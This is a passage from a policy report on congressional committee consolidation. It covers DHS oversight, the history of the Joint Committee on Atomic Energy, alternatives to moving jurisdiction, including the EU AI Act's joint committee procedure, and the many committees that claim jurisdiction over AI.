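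The subcommittees can weigh DHS's agencies against each other, which no authorising committee can do. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*, a version of the 2026 funding bill would have cut Border Patrol funding by $1.8 billion and the secretary's personal office by more than 60 per cent, while adding $873 million for FEMA and $553 million for the Coast Guard. Three different Senate committees have authority over the laws for the Border Patrol, FEMA and the Coast Guard, so none of them could propose that trade.

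The homeland security appropriations subcommittees have a mixed record on passing laws. In February 2026 the House finished 11 of the 12 annual spending bills, all but homeland security, according to the Associated Press' *House passes bill to end the partial government shutdown* (2026). In June President Trump signed a law providing about $70 billion for the Department of Homeland Security's immigration agencies until the end of the presidential term, according to CBS News' *Trump signs $70 billion immigration bill, capping lengthy fight over ICE funding* (2026). That ended the dispute but also took away much of the subcommittees' yearly leverage over those agencies.

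Committees run late on other subjects too. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its bills for the 2027 fiscal year on 16 November, more than six weeks after the year began. The homeland security panels should be judged against that standard, not the higher one the Armed Services committees usually set.

### What the successes share

| Change | Still has the subject? | Regular laws? | Fewer competing panels? |
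|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services, 1946 | Yes | A yearly act | Partly: two committees became one, but others still deal with defence |
| Senate energy committee, 1977 | Yes | No yearly act | Yes |
| Intelligence committees, 1976 and 1977 | Yes | Authorisation bills, without control of the money | No |
| House Financial Services, 2001 | Yes | Major laws, but no yearly act | Yes |
| Homeland security appropriations, 2003 | Yes | Yearly funding, often late | Yes |

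All five changes have lasted, including the weakest. Committee boundaries are hard to move, which protects new arrangements as well as old ones, so the first test, whether a change lasts, doesn't separate good consolidations from poor ones. Only Armed Services meets the benchmark of a yearly act that covers a whole department's policy. It was also the simplest merger, combining two committees that already did the same kind of work.

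The most useful similarity among the stronger cases is that something limited or offset the losers' losses. In 1946 everyone in Congress got a pay rise, and members of the old military committees could compete for seats on the new one. In 1977 the Senate abandoned the closures that would have hurt it most. In 2001 the old Commerce chair had left, and each of the two rivals to replace him got a committee. In 2003 the losers stayed on the committee that had taken their subjects.

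In the 2004 reorganisation of DHS oversight, the whips' plan offered the Commerce Committee nothing in exchange for jurisdiction over TSA. The committee's incoming chair, Ted Stevens, fought to keep that jurisdiction and won.

The start of a new Congress seems to help a consolidation that members have already agreed on, but it can't replace their agreement. The 1946 Act took effect at the start of a Congress, and the changes of 1977, 2001 and 2003 all came within the first five weeks of one, before members had settled into their committees and begun work on bills. Quayle's plan also arrived at the start of a Congress, but it failed. The House's homeland security rules of 2005 came at the same stage and passed with large exceptions. The Senate created its Veterans' Affairs Committee late in a Congress, in October of an election year.

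National shocks have done less to consolidate committees than reformers tend to assume. Congress created the intelligence committees in response to scandal and the homeland security committees in response to the September 11 attacks, but in both cases the older committees kept the jurisdiction they valued most. No catastrophe prompted the big transfers of 1946, 1977 and 2001. Members pushed for those because they were tired of overlapping meetings or wanted a committee to chair. The 2003 subcommittees did follow a shock, but the Appropriations committees only had to reorganize themselves to create them.

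Five cases can't prove much, and these are a biased sample, since each was included because authority moved. Two also date from the same two years. Comparing them with the failures helps a little, but the failures differ in other ways too. For example, no sitting senator helped write the former senators' plan of 1983. "Compensation" is also a vague term. Once a plan has passed, it's easy to find something that each loser received, and the Commerce Committee could be said to have received the Coast Guard in 2004.

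The evidence suggests that if a consolidation plan takes a valued subject from a committee chair who is staying on and gives that chair nothing in return, the plan will probably pass only after members remove that subject from it.

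## What does the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy show?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was Congress's strongest consolidation of authority over a technology, and current proposals for a joint AI committee cite it as a model. From 1946 to 1977, its eighteen members handled almost all legislation on nuclear weapons and nuclear power. They knew far more about the subject than their colleagues, and their bills usually passed with little dispute. They also promoted the industry they oversaw, which was a major reason Congress abolished the committee.

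### A subject nobody had held for long

When Congress took up atomic energy after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, few committees had much jurisdiction over it to lose. During the war the government had hidden the cost of the bomb in several agencies' budgets. The chairs of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees had approved the money without most members of Congress knowing about it.

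The committees still fought over atomic energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the joint committee. In September 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed a joint committee to study it, and the Senate agreed. The House did not act, because President Truman's allies there wanted to leave the subject with existing committees. The War Department then drafted a bill giving the military a large role. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee, but some senators objected to sending it to the Senate's military committee because that would suggest atomic energy was only for war.

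The Senate set up a special committee instead, under Brien McMahon, a first-term Connecticut Democrat. Meanwhile, Truman privately withdrew his support for the War Department's bill, partly because it would have limited his power to remove the people in charge. McMahon's committee wrote the law that Truman signed on 1 August 1946, the day before he signed the Legislative Reorganization Act.

Members of both chambers hardly debated the joint committee on the floor, arguing instead about patents, private enterprise and whether civilians could keep atomic secrets. Oversight of homeland security was much harder to consolidate, because the same committees had overseen the Coast Guard and customs for generations.

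### One committee for both chambers

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian agency that owned all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Section 15 created the joint committee, with nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. Congress had to send the committee every bill that related "primarily" to the AEC or atomic energy, and the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The committee could issue subpoenas, hire its own experts and use the staff of government departments.

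The Act left a lot unsettled, including how the committee would report bills to two chambers at once and which chamber would supply the chair. The committee worked this out as it went along. It decided questions by a majority of all eighteen members, then sent identical reports to the House and the Senate. If the chambers passed different versions, committee members negotiated the final text. This was rarely necessary. Only four of the yearly bills authorising the AEC's work from fiscal year 1958 on needed a formal conference between the chambers.

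The committee had about 20 staff, while the 1946 reorganisation allowed most committees ten. Members could join without giving up a seat elsewhere, so party leaders could recruit senior people. The leaders also made sure some came from Armed Services and Foreign Relations. The 2003 appropriations subcommittees were easy to accept for a similar reason.

The committee never controlled the AEC's budget. From 1951, up to three of its senators could sit with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered that budget. Three visiting members could not decide a budget by themselves, so Power Magazine, a trade publication, goes too far in describing this as the Senate essentially ceding the power of the purse. House appropriators refused any such arrangement and, according to observers at the time, saw the joint committee as an "irresponsible newcomer".

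### From being informed to taking part

For its first three years the committee was fairly passive. From late 1949 it began urging the AEC, which was willing but cautious, to expand its programmes, and it clearly did more than review decisions after they were made. One observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals, though this overstates its role, since presidents and scientists also influenced the hydrogen bomb decision.

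The committee's power and the nuclear industry grew together under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The law let private companies develop reactors, which the 1946 Act had largely reserved for the government. It also required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed, and any other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. Congress now had to authorise the AEC's new construction projects, and the committee wrote a bill for this every year from 1955. By 1963 the yearly bill covered everything the AEC did. Of the committees Congress has tried to consolidate, only Armed Services has a comparable record of regular lawmaking.

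In 1957 the committee shaped a second law, the Price-Anderson Act, named after committee members Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson. Utilities and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Act required reactor operators to buy private insurance, promised up to $500 million more in federal money, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. James Ramey, the committee's executive director, proposed the $500 million figure as a compromise with industry representatives who wanted no ceiling on the government's promise. The committee had found a practical way to get reactors built, but accident victims bore the risk of damage above the limit.

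Lewis Strauss, who became chair of the AEC in 1953, tested the duty to inform by withholding some information from the committee. He also advised President Eisenhower on atomic energy, and he argued that advice to a president should be confidential. Anderson led the committee's resistance. In 1958 Strauss turned down another term, and the committee's senators approved his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. McCone later sided with the committee against the budget policies of Eisenhower, who had appointed him.

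The committee could also stop some decisions without a new law. From 1951 the AEC had to submit any plan to share restricted data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days. Congress later added other kinds of decisions, including long contracts for electricity. Often the committee only had to threaten a veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without passing a law, so a modern committee could not have this power. Congress could still require an agency to notify a committee and wait before acting.

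By 1960 even a committee member, Craig Hosmer of California, complained of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. This matters for accountability because a committee that helps make a decision is poorly placed to criticise it later and has little motive to do so.

### What other members did not know

The rest of Congress had little chance to check the committee's work. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where it kept them. He also led a Foreign Relations subcommittee, and the military refused to tell that subcommittee where it had put atomic weapons overseas. He joined the joint committee in 1971 to find out.

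Harold Green and his co-author Rosenthal studied the committee in 1961 and found that Congress almost always followed it when its members were united, even against the president. Few others in Congress knew or cared much about the subject. They also had less choice because the committee gave both chambers the same finished bill and no rival committee was drafting another.

The committee eventually recognised the problem. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), a memorandum to President Gerald Ford, many members of Congress felt "inadequately informed" about nuclear matters. The bill, which Symington had sponsored, required the joint committee to report to both chambers every year, in unclassified form as far as possible. The committee supported it unanimously, but listed the hearings and reports it already published, which the AEC thought were ample.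 The members and the AEC both had a point, because a member could receive many publications about reactors and still not know where nuclear weapons were located.

Secrecy did not always serve the committee's own goals either. According to a 1982 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the committee made many basic decisions behind closed doors and relied on means other than legislation. As a result, Congress never passed a law committing the country to nuclear power as its main future source of electricity, and the industry's supporters had no commitment to cite when opinion turned.

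### Was the committee captured?

Capture usually means an industry has won over the people who are supposed to control it. The joint committee was a little different because its members were enthusiasts for atomic energy before a private industry existed to win them over. In December 1945 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told McMahon's special committee that atomic power "can cure as well as kill", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 1946 Act made developing atomic energy a national policy, subject to defence needs. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's "positive sense of mission" set it apart more than its unusual structure did.

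The industry's influence grew after 1954. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes electric utilities, the AEC and the joint committee as an "iron triangle", an alliance in which an industry, its agency and its congressional committee all benefit from keeping things as they are. The committee was also close to parts of the government. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had an influence over the committee that shocked Symington.

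The AEC was responsible both for promoting nuclear power and for making it safe. Anyone who thought it neglected safety could complain to Congress, but the complaint went to the Joint Committee, which wanted more reactors. For most of the Joint Committee's existence, no other committee except Appropriations had a say.

Critics therefore made their first big gains outside Congress. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to write its own environmental assessments rather than rely on the utilities' assessments. Licensing stopped for about 18 months. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on the systems that cool a reactor core in an accident. The hearings also lasted about 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony, along with accusations that the AEC had intimidated staff who raised doubts.

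### How the monopoly ended

Congress acted after the courts did. Bolling's 1974 plan for the House would have taken civilian nuclear power away from the joint committee. The House adopted a milder version that October, which left the joint committee's authority over bills unchanged but told the Interior Committee to review non-military nuclear programmes continuously. That autumn Ford also signed a law that abolished the AEC and ended its double role by giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency.

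The joint committee was also dividing over whether to become a committee on energy in general. Dixie Lee Ray, the AEC's chair from 1973, had already reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's usual approval. Several long-serving members retired or lost their seats in the 1976 elections. The same year Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

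In January 1977 the Democratic majority in the House stripped the committee of its power, and the Senate dropped it in a reorganisation passed the following month. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy abolished*, the formal change took effect on 20 September 1977. Other committees divided its subjects between them.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made the committee's fall a leading example of how such monopolies collapse. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991) outlined their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They followed eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, using magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional hearing records and regulatory data. In their account, an industry and its allies in government build a protected system while the public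 is enthusiastic about a new technology. The system can last for decades and then fall apart quickly. Americans believed in 1955 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter" but thought it dangerous twenty years later.

Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, tracked a series of issues through committee hearings and found that particular committees heavily favoured one side of an issue. New committees often claimed a subject once people had redefined it. On this account, nuclear power spread to other committees because it had become a question of safety and the environment as well as of science and defence, and the new committees heard from more critical witnesses. Committees can hold hearings on subjects whose bills go elsewhere, so hearings can spread to new committees before control of the bills does. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner,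 in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, add that chairs also use these hearings to push a rival committee into acting.

This account fits the nuclear case well, including the Interior Committee gaining oversight before the joint committee lost its authority over bills. It is less useful for predicting when a monopoly will fall. The outline describes the book as a study of how powerful interests "can be defeated", so it naturally focuses on interests that lost. The joint committee also survived for several years after opposition to reactors became common.

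### Safer plants or slower decisions?

Reactor licensing did become much slower, but most of the slowdown happened while the joint committee still existed. Benson found that the AEC took an average of 14 months to review construction permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, 40 months for those under review at the time, and 33 months for applications that arrived afterwards. Reviews of operating licences went from 21 months before the ruling to 46 months for those under review when it was issued. Review times for construction permits were already rising in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause of the slowdown, and the end of the joint committee in 1977 came too late to have started it.

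The delay seems to have come more from concerns about safety than from legal tricks. In a 1979 study that Benson draws on, Cohen examined the objections that opponents raised at construction permit hearings. Cases with objections about preventing or containing accidents took about 11 months longer than others, while purely procedural objections made no detectable difference. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, but Cohen concluded that the regulators were slower because they were themselves unsure about safety.

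Benson also finds that, among otherwise similar reactors, a 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents per month once the reactor was running. If that relationship holds over a wide range, a reactor whose review took twice as long would report about a quarter fewer incidents. These are low-level incidents that operators must report under standard criteria, and they may be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown. Benson adjusted for the reactors' technical features, age and operating conditions, but says that the data cannot establish cause.

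So closer scrutiny probably improved safety somewhat but also caused delay. How much Congress contributed to this is unclear. The courts and state governments changed at roughly the same time as the committees, as did the regulator, with a more independent AEC chair from 1971 and then a new agency, and nobody has separated their effects. Utilities also stopped proposing new plants by the 1980s, but high interest rates, lower forecasts of electricity demand and enormous cost overruns would have discouraged them under any committee system.

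The better-supported criticism of the joint committee is that Congress was late to address reactor safety. The only committee that understood reactors was committed to building them, so safety critics had to go to court first.

### What could be kept without the capture

| Feature | What it gave the committee | Role in the capture | Does it need a monopoly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to inform it | Knowledge of decisions before they were final | Small | No |
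| Large expert staff | Ability to question the agency | Small | No |
| Members who kept their other seats | Senior members and links to related committees | Small | No |
| Decades of service | Expertise | Mixed: members also grew attached to the programme | No |
| One bill for both chambers | Speed | Some: other members saw few alternatives | Yes |
| Sole access to secrets | Power over the rest of Congress | Large | Yes |
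| A mission to expand nuclear power | Unity | Large | No |

The duty to inform has outlasted the joint committee's monopoly. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* requires the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service notes that the two intelligence committees have had the same phrase in their founding rules since the 1970s. The 9/11 Commission still judged those committees weak, so the wording alone is not enough. The joint committee could enforce the duty because the AEC needed a yearly bill from its members and because its senators could hold up the agency's nominees. The AEC also had most of the information to give, whereas a duty on an agency would reveal much less about a technology that private companies develop.

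The effect of long service is harder to judge. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois joined the committee in 1946 and were still members in 1974. They must have known the subject very well, but by then they were also defending choices they had helped to make. The 9/11 Commission did not discuss this drawback when it opposed term limits for intelligence overseers. Staggered terms might reduce the problem, though committees would lose some expertise.

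Of the joint committee's features, speed depended most on its monopoly. Its bills moved quickly because one group of people wrote them, explained them to both chambers and settled any differences. Congress could keep one group in charge of bills but end its monopoly on information by letting other committees investigate and see the same documents. The House tried something like this from October 1974, when the Interior Committee could review civilian nuclear programmes while the joint committee still handled the bills. The arrangement lasted a little over two years, which was too short to learn much. By ending it, the House majority showed that it also wanted different people writing the laws.

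The committee also never worked in a Congress where different parties controlled the House and the Senate. Each party was limited to five of the nine seats from each chamber, so a divided Congress would have given the committee nine Democrats and nine Republicans, and neither party could have won a vote alone.

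## What can be achieved without moving jurisdiction?

Committee chairs who refuse to give up control of a subject will sometimes share the work on it. In the House, chairs have signed agreements, and leaders have set up temporary committees. Congress has also created outside commissions to draft laws, and the European Parliament made two rival committees write its AI law together. These methods have produced some important laws, but they have done very little to reduce the number of committees an agency must answer to.

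### Agreements between chairs

The simplest agreements set the boundary between two committees' subjects. In January 2007 Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, and James Oberstar, who chaired the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, signed one about FEMA and the Coast Guard. Bills on FEMA's preparation for disasters of every kind would go to Oberstar's committee, and Thompson's would have only a "jurisdictional interest" in them. The agreement favoured Oberstar's committee, the older of the two, and the Homeland Security Committee still reprinted it ten years later in its *Rules and Appendix* (2017).

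In 2017, Michael McCaul wanted the kind of authority over DHS that the Armed Services Committee has over the military. According to Nextgov's *House leaders back plan to authorize DHS* (2017), he instead got "the next best thing", a ten-point memorandum signed by eight chairs, who promised to make authorising the department a priority and to work with his committee on one comprehensive bill.

The most useful point was a procedure for clearing text and amendments in advance whenever they touched another committee's subject. A chair who has already approved a passage has less reason to demand the whole bill later. Still, the chair of Ways and Means could keep out anything he judged to affect revenue, and under point nine the agreement changed nobody's jurisdiction.

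The procedure seems to have worked in the House. McCaul introduced the bill on 8 June 2017, and it went to his committee alone. The House passed it on 20 July by 386 votes to 41, after forty minutes of debate, according to *DHS Authorization Act* (2017), a page on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor. But the House had also passed DHS authorisation bills in 2005 and 2007 without such a memorandum, so the agreement may have been helpful but not essential.

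The Senate passed neither those earlier bills nor this one. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing in February 2018 and approved a rewritten version on 7 March. In the committee's *Committee Advances DHS Reauthorization Bill*, its chair, Ron Johnson, hoped that senators would "quickly take up and pass" it. The bill was ready for the floor from April, but the Senate never voted on it.

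The bill was referred to only one Senate committee, not the several Nextgov had expected, so formal referral did not stop it. The bill's history does not show why it failed. However, no Senate chair had signed the House memorandum, and a bill without a slot on the Senate's calendar needs nearly every senator's cooperation to pass quickly. One important part of Johnson's version, which turned a DHS directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, became law separately that November.

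The House chairs also continued to defend their jurisdictions. In a letter printed in September 2017 (Congressional Record, 2017), the chair of the Intelligence Committee, who had signed the memorandum, asserted "exclusive jurisdiction" over the parts of DHS funded by the national intelligence budget. The chair also asked for three more bills to be sent to the committee.

### The second memorandum

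Thompson, who had returned as chair, obtained a new agreement in January 2021. Ten chairs signed it, with Agriculture and Financial Services joining the original eight committees. The text is at the back of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security 117th Congress* (2022). The chairs promised to consult each other before their committees voted on bills about individual DHS agencies. They dropped the 2017 procedure for clearing text in advance and added that signing did not mean supporting anyone's claim to bills about the department in general.

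The Atlantic Council (2021), which had campaigned for consolidation, called the memorandum the most significant reform of DHS oversight since shortly after the department's founding. Thompson also welcomed it, but said he regretted not getting more jurisdiction (Speaker Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Announces Agreement on Committee Jurisdiction Regarding Department of Homeland Security*, 2021). Defense Daily pointed out that the department's leaders would still answer to multiple committees.

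Its results were worse than those of the 2017 memorandum. In July 2021 Thompson introduced the *Department of Homeland Security Reform Act of 2021*, which went to three committees: his own, Judiciary, and Transportation and Infrastructure. According to LegiScan's *DHS Reform Act of 2021* (2021), it died in committee, last recorded in a subcommittee of Thompson's own panel. Rival committees may have discouraged him from pushing it, but they cannot have been the only obstacle.

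The bill would have required DHS to keep "one internal reporting structure" for dealing with Congress, a change that needed no committee to give anything up. A single structure might have made it harder for agency heads to take their complaints about the secretary to friendly committees.

The chairs probably let the memorandum lapse after that. *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security 118th Congress* (2025) includes no successor in its appendices, where the previous report had printed the 2021 text. The House made one formal change in January 2023, adding the department's cybersecurity work to the committee's jurisdiction. The committee had been handling cybersecurity bills for years, so this mostly confirmed existing practice, as David King's *Turf Wars* would predict.

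McCaul seems to have concluded that a memorandum was not enough. According to HSToday's *Past, Current House Homeland Chairmen Urge Pelosi and McCarthy*, he joined Thompson and Peter King in a November 2020 letter asking party leaders for "black letter jurisdiction", meaning jurisdiction set out in the written rules.

The committee can get laws passed without a memorandum if it is willing to work piecemeal. By its own count, 11 of its measures became law in 2013 and 2014 and 24 in 2015 and 2016, all before McCaul's agreement. These counts are generous because they include measures enacted as part of larger bills, such as the annual defence authorisation.

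### Deadlines and shared members

The task force that the Annenberg Foundation Trust at Sunnylands and the Aspen Institute convened in 2013 knew that the House and Senate were unlikely to redraw committee boundaries before 2015. For the meantime, it suggested deadlines for subcommittees considering urgent security bills, and a first authorisation bill for DHS. It also recommended that committees that claim jurisdiction over the department share some members.

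Deadlines address only one cause of delay. The 2017 bill spent six weeks in the House, then seven and a half months in a single Senate committee, and then more than eight months waiting for a floor vote that never came. A House deadline could not have shortened the time in the Senate.

Some committees shared members. Lamar Smith, who had defended divided oversight when he chaired Judiciary, sat on the Homeland Security Committee in 2017 while chairing the Science Committee. He signed the memorandum for Science. A shared member can tell each committee what the other is planning, which should reduce surprises and duplicate hearings, but can also warn one committee that another is about to take its subject. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy benefited from shared members partly because those members had no established jurisdiction over atomic energy to defend.

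### Temporary committees

The House used a temporary committee to create DHS. In June 2002 it set up a nine-member Select Committee on Homeland Security, led by the majority leader, Dick Armey. Most of the other members were also party leaders, including Tom DeLay and Nancy Pelosi. The standing committees sent in recommendations, and Armey's committee decided what to put before the House. It ended when President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act that November. A committee of party leaders could overrule the chairs because its members were responsible for the whole party's programme, and because the chairs were losing agencies to a new department but keeping their own jurisdiction.

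Most select committees are weaker. In 2007 Pelosi, by then Speaker, created one on energy independence and global warming, chaired by Ed Markey of Massachusetts. John Dingell of Michigan, whose Energy and Commerce Committee handled climate bills, said such committees were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Markey's committee had no power over bills, but it held dozens of hearings and voted in 2008 to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases. The House passed a large climate bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Markey was one of its two main authors, but he worked on it through Energy and Commerce, where he chaired a subcommittee. The Senate never voted on the bill. Republicans closed the select committee when they took over the House in 2011.

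Democrats created a second climate committee in 2019, chaired by Kathy Castor of Florida. It had no power over bills and could not issue its own subpoenas. Its 2020 plan made about 700 recommendations, and by the end of 2022 the committee counted more than 300 of them as law. It is hard to tell how much the committee contributed, because most of these came through very large spending and tax laws that other committees wrote, and Democrats would probably have passed many of the same measures without a select committee. Republicans closed this committee too, in January 2023.

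In the same month the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's clearest achievement is the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. Because their committee lacked jurisdiction over the bill, it went to Energy and Commerce, which approved it 50 to 0 two days later. The House passed it on 13 March, and President Biden signed a version on 24 April as part of a foreign aid package.

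This is much better evidence of influence than the climate committee's count, since the select committee's own leaders wrote the bill and a standing committee approved it almost at once. The bill's passage also depended on conditions that are hard to reproduce. The two parties agreed, the committee with jurisdiction was willing, and a foreign aid bill was available to carry it through the Senate. The select committee had no power over enforcement, which President Trump repeatedly postponed in 2025. The House renewed the committee that year, but it will expire with the present Congress unless the next House renews it.

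Select committees also add to an agency's workload, because they can ask for witnesses and documents while the standing committees keep holding their own hearings.

### A commission with draft bills

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence authorisation act of 2018 to devise a strategy against cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators, including its co-chairs, Senator Angus King of Maine and Gallagher, who would later lead the China committee. Its March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, and the commission drafted legislation for many of them so that a committee could put the text straight into a bill.

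The recommendations included a cybersecurity committee in each chamber and a National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate the agencies. Congress created the director in the defence authorisation act for 2021 but did not act on the committees. According to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), Congress "has shown no appetite" for consolidating its committees. It also has not revived the Office of Technology Assessment, its technical advisory body, which it closed in 1995.

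Congress had treated the 9/11 Commission's report in much the same way. Members seem far more willing to reorganise the executive branch than to reorganise Congress, even when experts recommend both in the same report.

The Solarium commission's members and former staff still publish a yearly scorecard. Its record on the original 82 recommendations rose every year until 2025.

| Year | Fully implemented | Share of 82 |
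|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 22% |
| 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| 2023 | 33 | 40% |
| 2024 | 39 | 48% |
| 2025 | 29 | 35% |

Another 34 per cent were close to implementation in 2025. Counting later papers, the commission has made 116 recommendations, of which 42 are in place and 37 are close. Together these make up 68 per cent of the total, though Ma and Montgomery describe them as more than three-quarters. The scorecard is a self-assessment, since Montgomery was the commission's executive director, but the reported drop of ten in one year makes it unlikely that the group was trying to flatter itself.

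Cuts and reorganisations in the executive branch caused the drop. In August 2025, for example, the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a cyber threat analysis centre that the commission had wanted to strengthen. The post of cyber director survived, and the Senate confirmed its third holder that month. But the director can only review agencies' cyber budgets, not change them. An oversight committee with a yearly bill might have defended the commission's reforms, or at least made the administration explain the cuts.

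The yearly defence bill was crucial to the commission's success. Other reformers can also attach proposals to it, including ones on homeland security. In September 2021 the House added a requirement to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to its version (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *House Passes Cyber Incident Reporting Legislation*, 2021). Negotiators left the requirement out of the final act, but it became law in a spending bill in March 2022. A proposal attached to a larger bill can become law without a committee of its own, but it depends on other committees' bills and on what their negotiators will accept.

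### Two committees and one text

The European Parliament also has disputes over jurisdiction. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, sent it the AI Act. The Parliament's internal market committee expected to lead because the Act regulates AI much as older laws regulate product safety. The civil liberties committee objected that the Act also covered facial recognition and policing. Other committees had claims too, and the argument lasted until December, when the Parliament's political leaders put the internal market and civil liberties committees jointly in charge of the Act.

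Under this procedure the two committees met and voted jointly on a single text. Brando Benifei was lead negotiator for the internal market committee and Dragoș Tudorache for civil liberties. Tudorache had chaired a temporary committee on AI that, like the House's select committees, could study the subject but not amend laws. Three more committees, on legal affairs, industry and culture, had a say over particular parts of the text.

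This differs from multiple referral in the House, where the leadership has to reconcile each committee's separate changes. In the joint committee, members who cared about police cameras also had to vote on rules for industrial machinery, and vice versa. That probably made the text more coherent, but the process was still slow. Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments, and the joint committee did not approve its version until May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. After negotiations with national governments, the full Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

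The Act took effect that August and applies in stages. Its transparency rules and the EU AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply then too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The same two committees continued their partnership in the next Parliament, handling that proposal jointly and running a joint group that monitors how the Act is working.

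Congress has done something similar once, with President Carter's energy plan in 1977. Speaker Tip O'Neill sent the plan to the House committees with jurisdiction, gave them a deadline, and had a special committee of 40 members, drawn largely from those committees, combine their work. The House passed the bill 244 to 177 that August. The Senate split the plan into separate bills, which Congress did not finish until October 1978. The special committee then disbanded, and the standing committees kept their jurisdictions.

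### Ranking the substitutes

| Rank | Substitute | Information gathered | Laws passed | Burden on agencies | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint handling of the AI Act | Substantial | One major law | Lower: one parliamentary text to negotiate | Continued after the 2024 election |
| 2 | Solarium commission | Substantial | Many, mostly through the defence bill | Unchanged | Five years of scorecards, with losses in 2025 |
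| 3 | House China committee | Substantial, with subpoenas | The TikTok law | Slightly higher | Renewed once |
| 4 | House climate committees | Many hearings and a long plan | Hard to attribute | Slightly higher | Each ended when the House changed hands |
| 5 | DHS memoranda | Little | No department-wide law | Unchanged | Renewed once in 2021, then apparently lapsed |
| 6 | Task force's interim steps | None | None | Unchanged | Hardly tried |

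The European procedure ranks first partly because its task was easier. The committees started with a complete draft from the Commission and could not drop the subject without rejecting that bill, whereas an American committee can ignore a subject indefinitely. Reformers in Congress could copy the joint vote, as O'Neill partly did, but a Speaker has to want the bill enough to impose a joint vote on several chairs.

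The commission and the China committee are closely matched. A commission covers more ground and can supply dozens of provisions, but it has no continuing power to summon anyone. The China committee has produced fewer laws that are clearly its own, but it can question companies and officials and respond to events. A select committee with subpoena power is the better choice if Congress mainly lacks information, while a commission is better if Congress already knows what it wants and needs text for the next large bill.

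## Is AI oversight following the same path?

Congressional oversight of AI already resembles oversight of DHS in the number of committees involved. At least nineteen committees claim part of the subject or have held a hearing on it since the start of 2025. But AI has no department of its own, and the organisations that most need watching are companies. Congress does not set their budgets, and the Senate does not confirm their leaders.

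### Who claims AI in Congress

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a guide for congressional staff in May 2026. It lists eight Senate committees and seven House committees with a claim to jurisdiction over AI. Each already oversaw an agency or a field that AI has since entered, and none has AI as its main subject.

| Ground for the claim | Senate committee | House committee |
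|---|---|---|
| Technical standards and the Commerce Department's AI centre | Commerce | Science |
| Consumer protection, through the Federal Trade Commission | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls on chips and models | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Cyber defence, through DHS | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| The Justice Department and the courts | Judiciary | Judiciary |
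| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| The intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| The Energy Department's laboratories and research | Energy and Natural Resources | Science |
| Diplomacy | Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs |

The House and Senate also divide AI oversight among their committees differently. The office that controls chip exports is part of the Commerce Department, yet it answers to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The department's standards agency answers to two other committees.

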